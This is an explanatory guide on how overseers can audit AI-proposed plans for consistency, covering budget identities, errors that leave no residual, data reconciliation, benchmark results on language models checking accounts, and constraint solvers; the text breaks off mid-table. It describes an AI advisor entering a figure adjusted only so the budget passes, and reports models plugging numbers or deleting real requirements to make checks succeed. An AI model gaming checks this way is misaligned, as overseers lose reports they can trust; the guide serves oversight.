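# How overseers can audit the internal consistency of plans proposed by AI advisors

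## What an overseer can learn from whether a plan adds up

A consistency audit checks whether the parts of a plan can all be true together. Accountants and budget officers have long done this sort of work. It is now also used on plans that AI systems write, because the person who must approve such a plan often lacks the time or expertise to verify every part.

The *advisor* is the AI system that proposes the plan. The *overseer* is the person who must accept the plan, reject it or send it back. The overseer is also the *principal* when the advisor makes the plan on their behalf. A *component* is one claim, number or step that somebody could check separately. A *consistency check* tests whether two or more components can be true together.

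Even an ordinary public plan has more parts than one reader can check. In May 2025 the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador released a health staffing plan with projections for 21 occupations over ten years and more than 100 recommendations, according to the Government of Newfoundland and Labrador's *Provincial Government Releases Health Human Resources Plan* (2025). The consulting firm Deloitte had written it for $1.6 million. Six months later The Independent, a local news outlet, reported in *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I* that the plan cited research papers that do not exist and were probably made up by AI. Fortune (2025) noted that the plan ran to 526 pages and that some of the made-up papers supported its cost-effectiveness analyses. According to CTV News, one of these papers supposedly weighed the costs and benefits of recruiting health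 workers locally instead of overseas.

### Why people rely on plans they cannot fully check

People most need advice on subjects they know little about, where they are also least able to check it. *LLM Wardens* (2026), a study of how people might resist manipulation by AI systems, describes users who let AI do their thinking, particularly in fields where they have no expertise. The researcher Carl Shulman, in an interview with 80,000 Hours, expects political leaders to do the same. In Shulman's example, a president could badly want a Covid-19 vaccine sooner but not understand the technology, or not have enough trusted experts to place at every point where the work might stall. AI advisors could fill both gaps. But Shulman also points out that someone who asks ChatGPT how the government should regulate OpenAI has reason to doubt an answer that suits OpenAI.

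The habit of trusting AI output too readily makes this worse. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* lists this "automation bias" among the safety report's concerns, and notes that human oversight becomes harder as systems become more autonomous.

*Scalable oversight* refers to methods people use to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully evaluate. The *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a statement of research priorities in AI safety, names two common approaches: giving a weaker overseer more computing power, and having capable systems debate each other. These methods are still mostly confined to research, since *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production.

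### The clinic plan

Suppose a city asks an AI advisor for a plan to open six clinics in three years, and the overseer is the city's finance director. The city starts with 10 in cash (all money is in millions) and receives a grant of 12 a year. Two clinics open each year. Each clinic costs 2.5 to build, employs 20 people at 0.1 per person and handles 10,000 visits a year. Equipment costs 2 a year for the whole programme.

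| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinics open | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Staff | 40 | 80 | 120 |
| Visits | 20,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 |
| **Opening cash** | 10 | 11 | 8 |
| Grant | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Building | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Staff pay | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Equipment | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total spending | 11 | 15 | 19 |
| **Closing cash** | 11 | 8 | 1 |

The finance director can redo all of this arithmetic in a few minutes and find that every line adds up. In year 3, for example, building, pay and equipment come to 5 + 12 + 2 = 19, and 8 + 12 − 19 leaves 1.

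Checking that the table adds up doesn't show whether a builder will finish a clinic for 2.5, whether 10,000 people a year will visit, or even whether the city can afford to keep its clinics. The table balances partly because it stops at year 3. In a fourth year, even with no building, pay and equipment would cost 14, and the city would have only a grant of 12 and the 1 left in the bank, leaving it 1 short.

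### Consistent, plausible and correct

A plan is *consistent* if its components can all be true together, *plausible* if they fit what people already know about the world, and *correct* if they are true. A forecast is true if what it predicts happens.

A correct plan must be consistent, because true statements cannot contradict each other, so a consistency check can catch errors. But a consistent plan can still be wrong. If pay were a tenth of its level, 0.01 a head, the plan would still balance with plenty of cash to spare, but that is implausibly low pay for a nurse. A figure of 0.12 may be just as plausible as 0.1, but it raises spending to 11.8, 16.6 and 21.4 and leaves the city with a shortfall of 3.8 at the end of year 3. At most one of these two figures is correct, and the finance director has to check a pay scale to find out which, because arithmetic can't settle it.

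Plausible components can also be inconsistent with each other. A staff of 100 in year 3 and a pay bill of 12 are each plausible, but at 0.1 per person the pay bill would be 10, so the two figures cannot both be right.

Coherentism, the theory that a belief is justified by its fit with a person's other beliefs, faces a version of this problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* describes two standard objections. The first is that fit among beliefs is internal, so it is unclear why it should be a guide to anything outside them. The second is that any coherent system could have an equally coherent rival that is incompatible with it. It is easy to make such a rival to the clinic plan. With pay at 0.12 and a grant of 14, the city ends its three years with 12.2, 9.6 and 2.2. This version adds up as well as the original but contradicts it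 on both pay and the grant.

According to the encyclopedia's account of the probabilistic side of the debate, under standard assumptions, agreement among claims can make them more credible only if they already have some credibility. Some parts of a plan therefore need outside support, such as a signed grant letter or a builder's quote.

An experienced reader can help fill the gap by noticing figures that look odd, but this works less well when the advisor is an AI system. Cook, in *Automation and Validation*, observes that AI results are "plausible by construction", though not always correct. A model that has learned from many budgets will tend to produce figures of the usual size, whether or not they are right for this city.

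A plausible document can win approval even when it doesn't fit the facts, as a case from Kingsland, Georgia, shows. The manager of the city, which has some 20,000 people, gave ChatGPT a set of data-centre regulations proposed in another county and asked for a Kingsland version, as Transformer reported in *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026). The council passed the ordinance unanimously, and one member praised the work without knowing who had done it, according to Wilkins (2026), in *City Manager Prompts ChatGPT*. But the ordinance reportedly referred to a zoning district that Kingsland does not have. The city's water superintendent did not recognise one of its fees and called another a mistake, and the council later rescinded the ordinance, as Downing recounts in *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance* (2026). The error about the zoning district was a mismatch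 between the ordinance and the city, so even a careful reader would have needed to know the city to find it.

### What a failed check proves, and what a passed one leaves open

Suppose the advisor had listed closing cash of 3 for year 3. Opening cash of 8 plus a grant of 12 minus spending of 19 is 1, so the four numbers cannot all be right. The mistake could be in any of them, or in several.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) presents a formal framework for testing models when nobody knows the right answers, and includes a forecasting example. A model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it doesn't, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, though nobody can tell in advance which.

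The French physicist Pierre Duhem made the same point about experiments more than a century ago. A physicist derives a prediction from a whole group of assumptions, so a failed prediction shows that the group contains an error, but "where this error lies is just what it does not tell us" (translation quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*). In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, Duhem compares a watchmaker with a doctor. The watchmaker can take a stopped watch apart and examine each wheel until he finds the broken one. The doctor cannot dissect the patient and has to infer the cause from symptoms that affect the whole body. A finance director can check the grant directly with one telephone call, as the watchmaker checks a wheel, but is much closer to the doctor's position when checking the number of visits in year 3.

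As Duhem argued, the error may lie in the background assumptions, which for an overseer include the check itself. If the city had also taken a bank loan of 2 in year 3, closing cash of 3 would be right, and the finance director's equation would be wrong because it leaves out loans. Reporting an error in a sound plan is a *false alarm*. Fluri and colleagues mostly avoid false alarms by testing only relations that must always hold. Every violation is then a real mistake, but this method finds fewer mistakes.

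A plan's main conclusion may also be sound even if the plan fails a check. Deloitte said it "firmly stands behind the recommendations" in the Newfoundland and Labrador plan, as The Independent reported in *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report*. Deloitte can say this without contradiction, because a recommendation to recruit locally can be good advice even if the paper cited for it does not exist. But the province has lost one reason to believe the advice, and someone would have to supply another.

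A passed check proves much less, because it rules out only the errors that would have made it fail. In a comparable example from the encyclopedia's entry on underdetermination, someone spends $10 on apples at $1 and oranges at $2. The total rules out six oranges, but it isn't enough to work out what the person bought, because four different baskets with at least one of each fruit cost exactly $10.

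Bookkeepers have a list of the errors that their own consistency check misses. The check, called a trial balance, sets out every account in two columns, debits and credits, whose totals must match. According to *3.4 Verification of accounting records*, from the English exam board AQA, it can reveal mistakes of addition, transposed digits and entries posted unequally to the two sides, but not a transaction left out altogether, a wrong figure in the original entry, or two errors that cancel. AAT Comment, a publication for accounting technicians, also warns students that accounts that balance may still contain errors. The clinic plan's missing fourth year resembles an omission, and a wrong pay rate resembles an error of original entry.

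How much a pass should reassure the overseer depends on how often faulty plans pass. Let *p* be the probability, before the check, that the plan is sound, and *q* the probability that a faulty plan passes. If sound plans always pass, Bayes' rule gives

P(sound, given a pass) = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*).

Suppose a finance director is 60% confident that a plan is sound, and that sound plans always pass the consistency check. If a quarter of faulty plans also pass, a pass raises her confidence to about 86%. If nine in ten faulty plans pass, it raises her confidence only to about 63%, and the check was hardly worth running. Checking the arithmetic is equally easy in both cases, but how much she learns from it depends on the kind of error the plan is likely to contain.

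### Three kinds of error

An *isolated slip* is a mistake in one component that leaves the others unchanged. Suppose the advisor writes year 2 staff pay as 6 when it should be 8, and leaves total spending at 15. Building, pay and equipment now add up to 13 instead of 15, and the finance director sees the gap at once. Consistency checks work best on isolated slips, provided that some other component depends on the wrong number.

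A *shared false assumption* is a mistake that several components of a plan rely on, so they are all wrong but still agree with each other. The pay rate of 0.1 is used to calculate the pay bill for every year, which in turn affects total spending and closing cash. If the true rate is 0.12, all of those figures are wrong even though the arithmetic is correct. Asking the advisor to check its own plan may not help. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) argues that a model's self-checks cannot detect errors that it makes consistently. Strict methods do not protect against this kind of error either. Cook describes collision-avoidance software for aircraft that came with a formal proof of correctness, but the proof held only for two objects flying at precisely constant velocity and precisely the same altitude, which real aircraft do not do.

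The third kind is a *number adjusted to pass*. Suppose equipment in year 3 will really cost 4. Spending would then be 21, and the city would end the year 1 short, which the finance director would reject. The advisor enters 2 instead, and the plan ends the year with 1 in hand. The advisor may not intend to deceive anyone. If its training or instructions favour balanced budgets, it could arrive at 2 just because that figure works. Either way, the pass is almost worthless as evidence of what equipment will cost, because the advisor would have made the budget balance whatever the true figure was.

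## Budget and resource identities

The finance director used two equations to redo the clinic plan's arithmetic. Total spending had to equal building plus staff pay plus equipment, and closing cash had to equal opening cash plus the grant minus total spending. These are *identities*, equations that must hold by definition. An identity's *residual* is the amount by which its two sides differ. The slip in year 2 staff pay, for example, left a residual of 2.

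An overseer can impose four relations on almost any plan that uses money, people or materials.

| Relation | Clinic plan, year 3 |
|---|---|
| Parts sum to their total | 5 + 12 + 2 = 19 |
| Opening balance plus flows equals closing balance | 8 + 12 − 19 = 1 |
| One party's payment is another's receipt | The city receives 12, so the funder's accounts must show a payment of 12 |
| Use does not exceed what is available | 60,000 visits fit within six clinics that handle 10,000 each |

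The rule that use cannot exceed capacity is an inequality, but an overseer can turn it into an identity by writing down the unused amount. Use plus unused capacity must equal total capacity, and the unused amount must not be negative. Closing cash is one such unused amount. The plan has no unused visit capacity in year 3, so it has no slack if one clinic opens late.

### From merchants' ledgers to national accounts

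Merchants in Florence and Venice caught their own mistakes by recording every transaction twice. According to the Mathematical Association of America (MAA), Luca Pacioli's *Summa*, a 1494 mathematics book, may contain the first published explanation of the method, though Venetians had already used it for about two hundred years. Pacioli's rule was that "if you make one creditor, you must make someone debtor". When a city pays a builder 5, for example, its bookkeeper subtracts 5 from the cash account and adds 5 to the buildings account. The trial balance depends on this double recording, which the MAA calls a built-in tool for detecting errors.

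In the Second World War, British economists applied the same idea to a whole country. John Maynard Keynes, working on war finance at the Treasury, compared the country's total resources with its consumption, investment and war spending. Two young economists, James Meade and Richard Stone, collected and organised the statistics, according to the Nobel Prize's *Press release* on Stone's 1984 award.

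Most transactions in a country involve two parties that each record the transaction twice, making four entries. This principle appears as a rule called *Double entry/quadruple entry* in an earlier version of the European Union's accounting standards, and *Regulation (EU) No 549/2013* (2013) still lists it. For the clinic grant, the city records a receipt and a rise in cash, while the funder records a payment and a fall in cash. The advisor wrote only the city's entries, so the funder's are better evidence.

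Economists often arrange such payments in a square table called a social accounting matrix. Each entry is the money that one agent receives from another, and each agent's total spending must equal its total receipts, as *Parallel Optimization* (2026) explains. If every account but one balances, the last one must balance too, because the row totals and the column totals both add up to the sum of all payments. A table with ten accounts therefore gives an overseer nine independent checks. Stock-flow consistent models, which economists use to follow money and debt through an economy, also require every stock to change by exactly the flows and price changes that the model records. The clinic plan follows a simple version of this rule, since year 3 opens with the 8 in cash left at the end of year 2.

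### Errors that leave no residual

Overseers can use algebra to find exactly which errors a set of identities can catch. They put the seven money figures for year 3 in a list, *x*. They then write each identity's coefficients as a row of a matrix, *A*, and its right-hand side as an entry in a second list, *b*.

| | Opening cash | Grant | Building | Staff pay | Equipment | Total spending | Closing cash | *b* |
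|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending identity | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cash identity | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The true figures satisfy *Ax* = *b*. Suppose the advisor reports *x* + *e*, where *e* lists the error in each figure. The residuals are

*A*(*x* + *e*) − *b* = *Ax* − *b* + *Ae* = *Ae*.

The residuals depend only on the errors, and they fail to reveal an error exactly when *Ae* = 0. If the advisor understates staff pay by 2 and changes nothing else, the spending identity has a residual of −2. If the advisor also lowers total spending by 2 and raises closing cash by 2, both residuals are zero.

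With *n* figures and *r* independent identities, the errors that the identities can't detect form a space of *n* − *r* dimensions. Someone could choose *n* − *r* of the figures freely and calculate the rest to fit. The year 3 budget has seven figures and two identities, so five figures are free. A signed letter that confirms the grant adds the equation "grant = 12" and leaves four free.

An extra identity catches errors that the others miss only if it does not follow from them. The finance director might also check that opening cash plus the grant, minus building, pay and equipment, equals closing cash. This is the cash identity minus the spending identity, so any plan that passes those two checks also passes this one.

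The identities in even a very detailed set of accounts leave many figures undetermined. *Point and probabilistic forecast reconciliation for general linearly constrained multiple time series* (2023) uses the quarterly accounts of the euro area, which measure the economy by output, income and expenditure. After removing redundant identities, the researchers could calculate 358 of the data series from the other 311, but statisticians had to get those 311 from sources outside the identities.

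A wrong wage is invisible in the same way. The Pontifical Academy of Sciences' *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* notes that an entry for a product in a set of accounts is a quantity multiplied by a price. The same is true of labour, so staff pay of 12 in year 3 is 120 people at 0.10 each. If the true wage is 0.12, the year 3 figures contain these errors.

| Year 3 | Reported | True | Error |
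|---|---|---|---|
| Opening cash | 8 | 5.6 | +2.4 |
| Grant | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Building | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Staff pay | 12 | 14.4 | −2.4 |
| Equipment | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total spending | 19 | 21.4 | −2.4 |
| Closing cash | 1 | −3.8 | +4.8 |

The wrong wage makes both pay and total spending 2.4 too low, so the spending identity still holds. The cash identity also holds, because opening cash is 2.4 too high, spending is 2.4 too low and closing cash is 4.8 too high (2.4 + 2.4 − 4.8 = 0). Opening cash still matches year 2's closing cash, which is also 2.4 too high. The wrong wage therefore hides the shortfall without breaking any identity.

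Adding the identity "pay = wage × staff" does not expose a problem, because the plan satisfies it: 0.10 × 120 = 12. But if the city's payroll shows that comparable staff cost 0.12 each, the finance director can add the equation "wage = 0.12", which the plan fails because its wage is 0.02 lower.

### Tracing a residual to its source

If only one figure is wrong, the residuals equal that figure's column in *A* multiplied by the size of the error, which can narrow the search. Suppose again that the advisor lists closing cash of 3 for year 3, which breaks the cash identity. A single mistake in total spending would also have broken the spending identity, but that identity holds. Total spending is therefore probably right, unless one of its parts is also wrong.

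Opening cash, the grant and closing cash could each still be wrong. Their columns are the same apart from sign, so these two identities cannot distinguish an error in one from an error in another.

More identities make the search easier. Suppose the plan's hiring annex lists 100 staff in year 3, but the main table lists 120. The finance director tests the annex against the rest of the plan.

| Check | Result |
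|---|---|
| Staff pay = wage × annex headcount | Fails: 12 against 10, a residual of 2 |
| Annex headcount = 20 × number of clinics | Fails: 100 against 120, 20 people short |
| Building + staff pay + equipment = total spending | Holds |
| Opening cash + grant − total spending = closing cash | Holds |

The annex headcount is the only figure that appears in both failed checks, so a mistake there is the simplest explanation. But the annex could be right if the wage and the figure of 20 staff per clinic are both wrong, since 100 staff paid 0.12 each would also cost 12. Before changing 100 to 120, the finance director should ask how many people the city means to hire and what it will pay them.

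### How much rounding can excuse

Rounding can leave a small residual even when the underlying figures are correct. A figure given to the nearest 0.1 can be off by 0.05. The spending identity contains four figures, so rounding can explain a residual of up to 0.2, and the finance director should not report a smaller residual as an error. If the advisor rounds to whole millions, the limit rises to 2. A real error of 1, as large as the city's closing cash in year 3, could then be mistaken for rounding.

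Multiplying a rounded figure also multiplies its rounding error. If the plan gives the wage to the nearest 0.01, the true wage could differ by up to 0.005 per person, so the total for 120 people could be off by up to 0.6 a year. In general, the largest discrepancy that rounding can explain is the sum, over all figures in the identity, of half the figure's rounding unit times the absolute value of its coefficient.

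For long sums, this limit is much larger than the residual that rounding usually produces. If 100 figures each carry an independent rounding error of up to half a unit, the worst possible residual is 50 units, but the typical one is only about 3. An overseer who sets the tolerance at 6 instead of 50 will catch many more real errors but will also wrongly flag about one sound sum in twenty. A flat tolerance of, say, 5% of the total lacks this justification because it depends on the size of the budget, not on how precisely the plan states its figures.

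### Adjusting figures that disagree

Sometimes figures disagree because different people estimated them separately, not because anyone made a mistake. National accountants face this all the time. *Parallel Optimization* quotes Stone, who thought a country's accounts could not be estimated directly without discrepancies because the information is always to some degree "incomplete, inconsistent and unreliable". But someone who has to allocate money cannot use figures that break the identities, a point that *Coherent forecast combination for linearly constrained multiple time series* (2024) makes about forecasts.

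*Data reconciliation* adjusts all the figures together until they fit. Modern versions draw on Stone, Champernowne and Meade (1942), in *The Precision of National Income Estimates*. The method looks for the consistent figures closest to the original ones, and it counts a change to a reliable figure as more costly than the same change to an unreliable one. If *y* is the list of original estimates and *W* is a matrix that holds the variance of each estimate's error (and the covariances between them), the adjusted list is

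*y* − *WA*ᵀ(*AWA*ᵀ)⁻¹(*Ay* − *b*).

Apart from notation, this is the least-squares formula in *Cross-temporal forecast reconciliation* (2020). The last bracket contains the residuals, and the matrices in front of it determine how much of each residual goes to each figure. With one identity and independent errors, each figure's share of the residual is proportional to its variance.

Suppose the city's departments estimate year 3 costs at 5 for building, 12 for staff pay and 2 for equipment, while the treasurer separately estimates total spending at 22. The departments' figures add up to 19, which is 3 less than the treasurer's total. A signed contract fixes the price of equipment, so it gets a variance of 0. Building costs are very uncertain and get a variance of 4. Pay and the treasurer's total get 1 each. The variances sum to 6, so raising building closes four-sixths of the gap, and building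 goes up by 2 to 7. Pay rises by 0.5 to 12.5, and the total falls by 0.5 to 21.5. The figures now agree, since 7 + 12.5 + 2 = 21.5.

The result is only as reliable as the variances. *Fully reconciled GDP forecasts from Income and Expenditure sides* (2020) estimated them from the errors of past forecasts, and a city could do the same by comparing old budgets with what it actually spent. The overseer shouldn't let the advisor choose the variances, because that would also let the advisor decide which figures get adjusted.

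Reconciliation can also make correct figures wrong. If the treasurer had typed 22 when the answer was 19, the method would have raised a correct building cost from 5 to 7. An overseer should look for slips first, and treat a large adjustment as a warning. *Reconstructing Subnational Labor Indicators in Colombia* (2025), which rebuilt past employment statistics, gave each annual figure an uncertainty of 5%, with a minimum of ten thousand people. Its procedure stopped if any year's figure had to change by more than 10%. Reconciliation also cannot repair the wage error, because the residuals there are zero and the formula leaves every figure as it was.

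### How well language models check the books

A computer can do all of these checks routinely. An overseer could also give the whole plan to a second language model and ask whether it adds up. *FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026) tested how well that works on company accounts. Panda took the annual filings of 43 large US companies, kept a consistent version of each, and made other versions with exactly one planted error. Most errors changed a figure by 0.5% to 20%. Some errors broke a sum within one statement, and others broke a link between statements, such as the match between net income in the income statement and in the cash flow statement.

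The models received 105 sets of statements, 43 clean and 62 with an error, along with a checklist of relations to test. Nine of the fourteen complete model runs flagged 95–100% of the clean sets, and seven of those nine flagged all of them. These nine runs caught nearly all the planted errors, but only because they flagged nearly everything. If the finance director is 60% confident in a plan and such a model reports an error, she should still be about 60% confident.

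The models usually added correctly but misjudged whether the list of figures was complete, so a calculator would not have prevented most of the false alarms. Panda reviewed the 41 false alarms from one model, GPT-4.1, and found that 39 pointed to real gaps between the visible figures. For Cisco, the model added cash, unpaid customer bills and inventory, got $18.2 billion, and compared this with total current assets of $35.0 billion. The statement had left out other current assets worth $16.8 billion. The checklist encouraged the mistake because it included a check that those three items equalled the total. Panda therefore does not claim that the same models would raise as many false alarms with a better prompt.

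Claude Sonnet 4 did far better, catching all 62 errors with no false alarms. But some of the planted errors were easy to spot because they had decimals in a statement that otherwise uses whole millions. For example, raising $532 million by 0.5% gives $534.66 million. When Panda rounded the altered figures, the share of errors that Claude Sonnet 4 caught fell from 100% to 79%, still with no false alarms. There were only 43 clean statements, so its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 8%. Two later models from the same company, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, flagged every clean statement, so an overseer cannot assume that a newer model will be a better checker.

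Panda also wrote an ordinary program that tested 15 identities. It caught 52.8% of the full set of 1,942 planted errors and raised no false alarms. It caught every error in the links between statements but only 31% of the errors in sums within a statement. At its tightest tolerance, it caught small and large errors about equally often, so detection depended on whether the program had an identity for the altered figure. With the tolerance at 5%, it caught only 21.5% of the errors. When it caught an error, it correctly identified the altered figure 62.6% of the time.

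Panda then extended the program to 30 relations, and it caught every error but also flagged every clean statement. Some of the added relations were not true identities. One treated capital expenditure as all of a company's investment spending, which also includes items such as acquisitions. The program's perfect record with 15 checks was also partly due to test data that were cleaner than real plans would be. Panda had discarded companies with inconsistent data and filled some gaps using the identities themselves, so the clean statements were sure to pass.

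Older models had looked more promising on false alarms. In *Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 the underlying transactions as well as the financial tables. Both models accepted every clean table and rejected every table with a single error. The transaction records may explain the difference, since they left the models less to guess about missing items. The models were much worse at finding and fixing the error. In the single-error cases, GPT-3.5 Turbo completed the whole audit, including the right accounting standard and a corrected table, 2.5% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 4.1% of the time.

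### When the model has to build the accounts

An AI advisor usually has to produce a budget from scattered documents before anybody can check it. *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested this step with made-up businesses in eight industries. Each case contained documents such as invoices, bank statements and contracts, some of them irrelevant. The model had to write the bookkeeping entries, cite the documents behind each one, and produce a balance sheet. In 230 of the 710 cases, the documents contradicted each other, and the correct response was to identify the contradiction and produce no balance sheet.

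On the other 480 cases, the researchers scored the balance sheet the model reported. They also ran the model's entries through a bookkeeping program and scored the resulting balance sheet.

| Model | Reported balance sheet correct | Correct after a program added up the model's entries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46.5% | 46.3% |
| Grok-4.3 | 31.0% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.5% | 54.8% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 6.7% | 47.3% |
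| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.9% | 29.2% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.3% | 30.2% |

Four of the six models often wrote entries that led to the right balance sheet but then reported a wrong one. Having a program do the addition would have raised their scores by 26 to 41 percentage points. Agreement between entries and totals is weak evidence that either is correct, as the other two models show. GPT-5's entries and balance sheets scored almost the same, but more than half of each were wrong. Grok-4.3's balance sheets matched its entries but left out much of the business, because it wrote only 40% as many entries as it should have.

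Correct totals were also weak evidence that the entries behind them cited the right documents. In a smaller set of 143 cases, Gemini 3 Flash cited the wrong documents for 52% of the entries that had the right account and amount. Telling it more firmly to cite the right ones lowered that figure by only 1.4 percentage points.

Tumpati and colleagues then tried telling models about their residuals. The program compared each model's reported balance sheet with the one its entries implied, listed the differences, and gave the model one chance to revise. This raised the share of correct balance sheets by 30 to 33 points for the three models. But two of them became much worse at spotting contradictory documents. Claude Haiku 4.5's score fell by 52 points and Qwen 3 235B's by 17, while a fall of 13 points for Gemini 3 Flash could have been chance. The models tended to make the numbers agree when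 they should have reported that the documents contradicted each other. An overseer who sends a residual back to an advisor may likewise get a *plug*, a number inserted only to make the identity hold. It is safer to ask for the cause of the residual, with the document that proves it, before asking for a new total.

### Leaving the arithmetic to a program

A short program should do the checking whenever the overseer can write down the identity in advance and the plan lists every figure the identity uses. The clinic budget meets both conditions, and a few spreadsheet formulas would be enough. The program gives the same answer every time, and anyone can read it to see what it tests. The overseer, or someone else other than the advisor, should write it and set the tolerance based on how the plan's figures are rounded.

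A language model is more useful for the parts that take reading and judgement. It can pull figures from contracts and annexes, suggest identities the overseer had not thought of, and propose reasons for a residual, such as a loan missing from the table. The overseer should confirm a suggested identity before adding it to the program, because the jump from 15 relations to 30 in Panda's test shows how much harm a few false ones can do. The advisor can help by stating whether each list is complete and by giving any remaining items their own line.

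Before relying on the program, the overseer can run it on old budgets that turned out to be sound, to see how often it raises false alarms, and on budgets with planted errors, to see which errors it misses. The overseer can also use the matrix *A* to find which figures somebody could change without leaving a residual, as long as they made matching changes elsewhere. In year 3 of the clinic plan, once the funder has confirmed the grant, these include every money figure in the table except the grant.

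## Deadlines, dependencies and conflicting requirements

The clinic budget contains no dates, so it could balance every year even if no clinic could open on time. To check the timetable, the overseer writes its deadlines and requirements as *constraints*, conditions that the plan's dates and quantities must meet. Budget equations are constraints too, but most timetable constraints are inequalities ("no later than") or rules ("only if").

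### Turning sentences into constraints

The overseer first copies each requirement out of the plan as a separate statement. "Trained staff will be in place when the clinic opens on 1 September" contains two requirements, a date and a rule about staff. *RunAgent* (Srivastava, Khojastepour and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that splits prose tasks into single conditions in this way and tests each step of a plan against them. It also reports that language models told to do something "for all" items usually do it for only some of them. If a rule applies to every clinic, the overseer should count a separate constraint for each of the six clinics.

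The next step is to translate each statement into a formula. In the table below, dates are in months after 1 January, so 1 September is 8 and 1 October is 9.

| Kind | Statement | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Staff finish training before the clinic opens | trained ≤ opening |
| Duration | Training takes at least nine months | trained − hired ≥ 9 |
| Capacity | The training centre has 40 places | people in training ≤ 40, every month |
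| Condition | A clinic that treats children has a children's nurse | treats no children, or children's nurses ≥ 1 |

If the plan gives every date, a short program can put the dates into the formulas and list the formulas that fail. A *solver*, a program that searches for values satisfying all the constraints together or proves that none exist, can also determine whether other dates would work. The overseer can check the solver's schedule by putting its dates into the same formulas. If the solver finds that no schedule exists, she needs to know which statements conflict.

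### Cycles and the critical path

Some plans can't work no matter what dates are set. Suppose the health department licenses a clinic only after it is staffed, the city hires staff only after the grant arrives, and the funder pays the grant only to licensed clinics. Each step waits for another, so none can come first. This is a *cycle* in the plan's dependency graph, a diagram with an arrow from each step to the steps that wait for it.

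A program can find cycles by crossing out every step that depends on no other step, then every step that depends only on crossed-out steps, and so on. If steps remain that it can't cross out, they include a cycle. Someone then has to remove a dependency, for example by persuading the funder to accept a provisional licence, because extending the deadline won't help.

If there are no cycles, the same pass through the graph gives the earliest start date for each step. A step can start once all the steps it depends on have finished. Suppose building and training for the first clinic both start on 1 January.

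| Step | Waits for | Months | Earliest finish | Slack (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building | – | 6 | 1 July | 2 |
| Fitting equipment | Building | 1 | 1 August | 2 |
| Training | – | 9 | 1 October | 0 |
| Opening | Equipment and training | 0 | 1 October | 0 |

The *critical path* is the chain of steps that takes longest. Here it consists of training alone, so a faster builder would not bring the opening forward. Shortening the training course would bring it forward by at most two months, because the equipment isn't ready until 1 August.

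This calculation leaves out capacity. If one crew has to build the first year's two clinics one after the other, the second won't have its equipment until 1 February of the next year. An overseer can treat the end of the critical path as the earliest date the dependencies allow, and use a solver to account for shared crews, rooms and staff.

### Minimal conflicting sets

Suppose the advisor's plan contains these four statements:

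- Hiring starts on 1 January.
- Training takes nine months.
- The clinic opens on 1 September.
- The clinic needs trained staff on opening day.

Staff hired on 1 January would finish their nine-month training on 1 October, a month after the planned opening. The hiring date, the training length, the opening date and the requirement that staff be fully trained cannot all hold, but any three can. The city could hire on 1 December, find an eight-month course, open on 1 October, or open with staff who have a month of training left.

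These statements form a *minimal conflicting set*, which computer scientists call a minimal unsatisfiable core. They cannot all be met together, but removing any one of them makes it possible to meet the rest. A real plan might have hundreds of constraints, and if a solver reports only "no solution", the overseer has to search through all of them to find the conflict.

Sarkar (2026), in *From Errors to Proofs*, uses deletion filtering to find a minimal set of conflicting constraints. The program removes each constraint in turn and runs the solver on the rest. If the rest still conflict, it discards the removed constraint. Otherwise it puts the constraint back. After one pass, the remaining constraints form the minimal set. In one of Sarkar's examples, a roster for six workers over five days, the set had seven constraints: the staffing requirement for the last day and a limit on how much each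 worker could work.

A plan can contain several conflicts, so the overseer should run the solver again after each repair. She also has to decide which of the conflicting statements to give up, since the solver doesn't determine whether the opening date matters more than the full course.

An advisor that learns only that no solution exists may drop requirements that matter. Sarkar gave language models 14 impossible problems, had them write the constraints for a solver, and let them revise after each failure. When DeepSeek-V3.2 was told only that the solver had found nothing, it deleted or weakened real requirements until it had a false solution to 11 of the 14. When it also saw a minimal set of conflicting requirements and was told that the problem might really be impossible, it produced only one false solution. A stronger model, Gemma 4 31B, produced none with either kind of feedback, so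 the benefit may be limited to weaker models. An overseer can guard against deleted requirements by testing every revised plan against her own copy of the original list.

### Farkas certificates

If the constraints are linear, the overseer can use a *Farkas certificate* to confirm a conflict by hand, without trusting the solver. The certificate is a list of nonnegative weights, one for each constraint. When she multiplies each constraint by its weight and adds the results, she gets an obvious contradiction. In the clinic example, every weight is 1, so she only has to add the constraints.

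| Statement | Constraint | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring starts no earlier than 1 January | hired ≥ 0 | 1 |
| Training takes at least nine months | trained − hired ≥ 9 | 1 |
| The clinic opens by 1 September | −opening ≥ −8 | 1 |
| Staff finish training before opening | opening − trained ≥ 0 | 1 |

When she adds the left-hand sides, every date cancels, leaving 0. The right-hand sides add up to 0 + 9 − 8 + 0 = 1. Together, the four constraints therefore imply that 0 ≥ 1, which is false. The 1 means that the plan misses its deadline by one month.

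Other conflicts need unequal weights. Suppose the council caps staff pay in year 1 at 3.5, but the plan opens at least two clinics with at least 20 staff each, every one of them paid 0.1, for a total of at least 4.

| Constraint | Weight | Weighted constraint |
|---|---|---|
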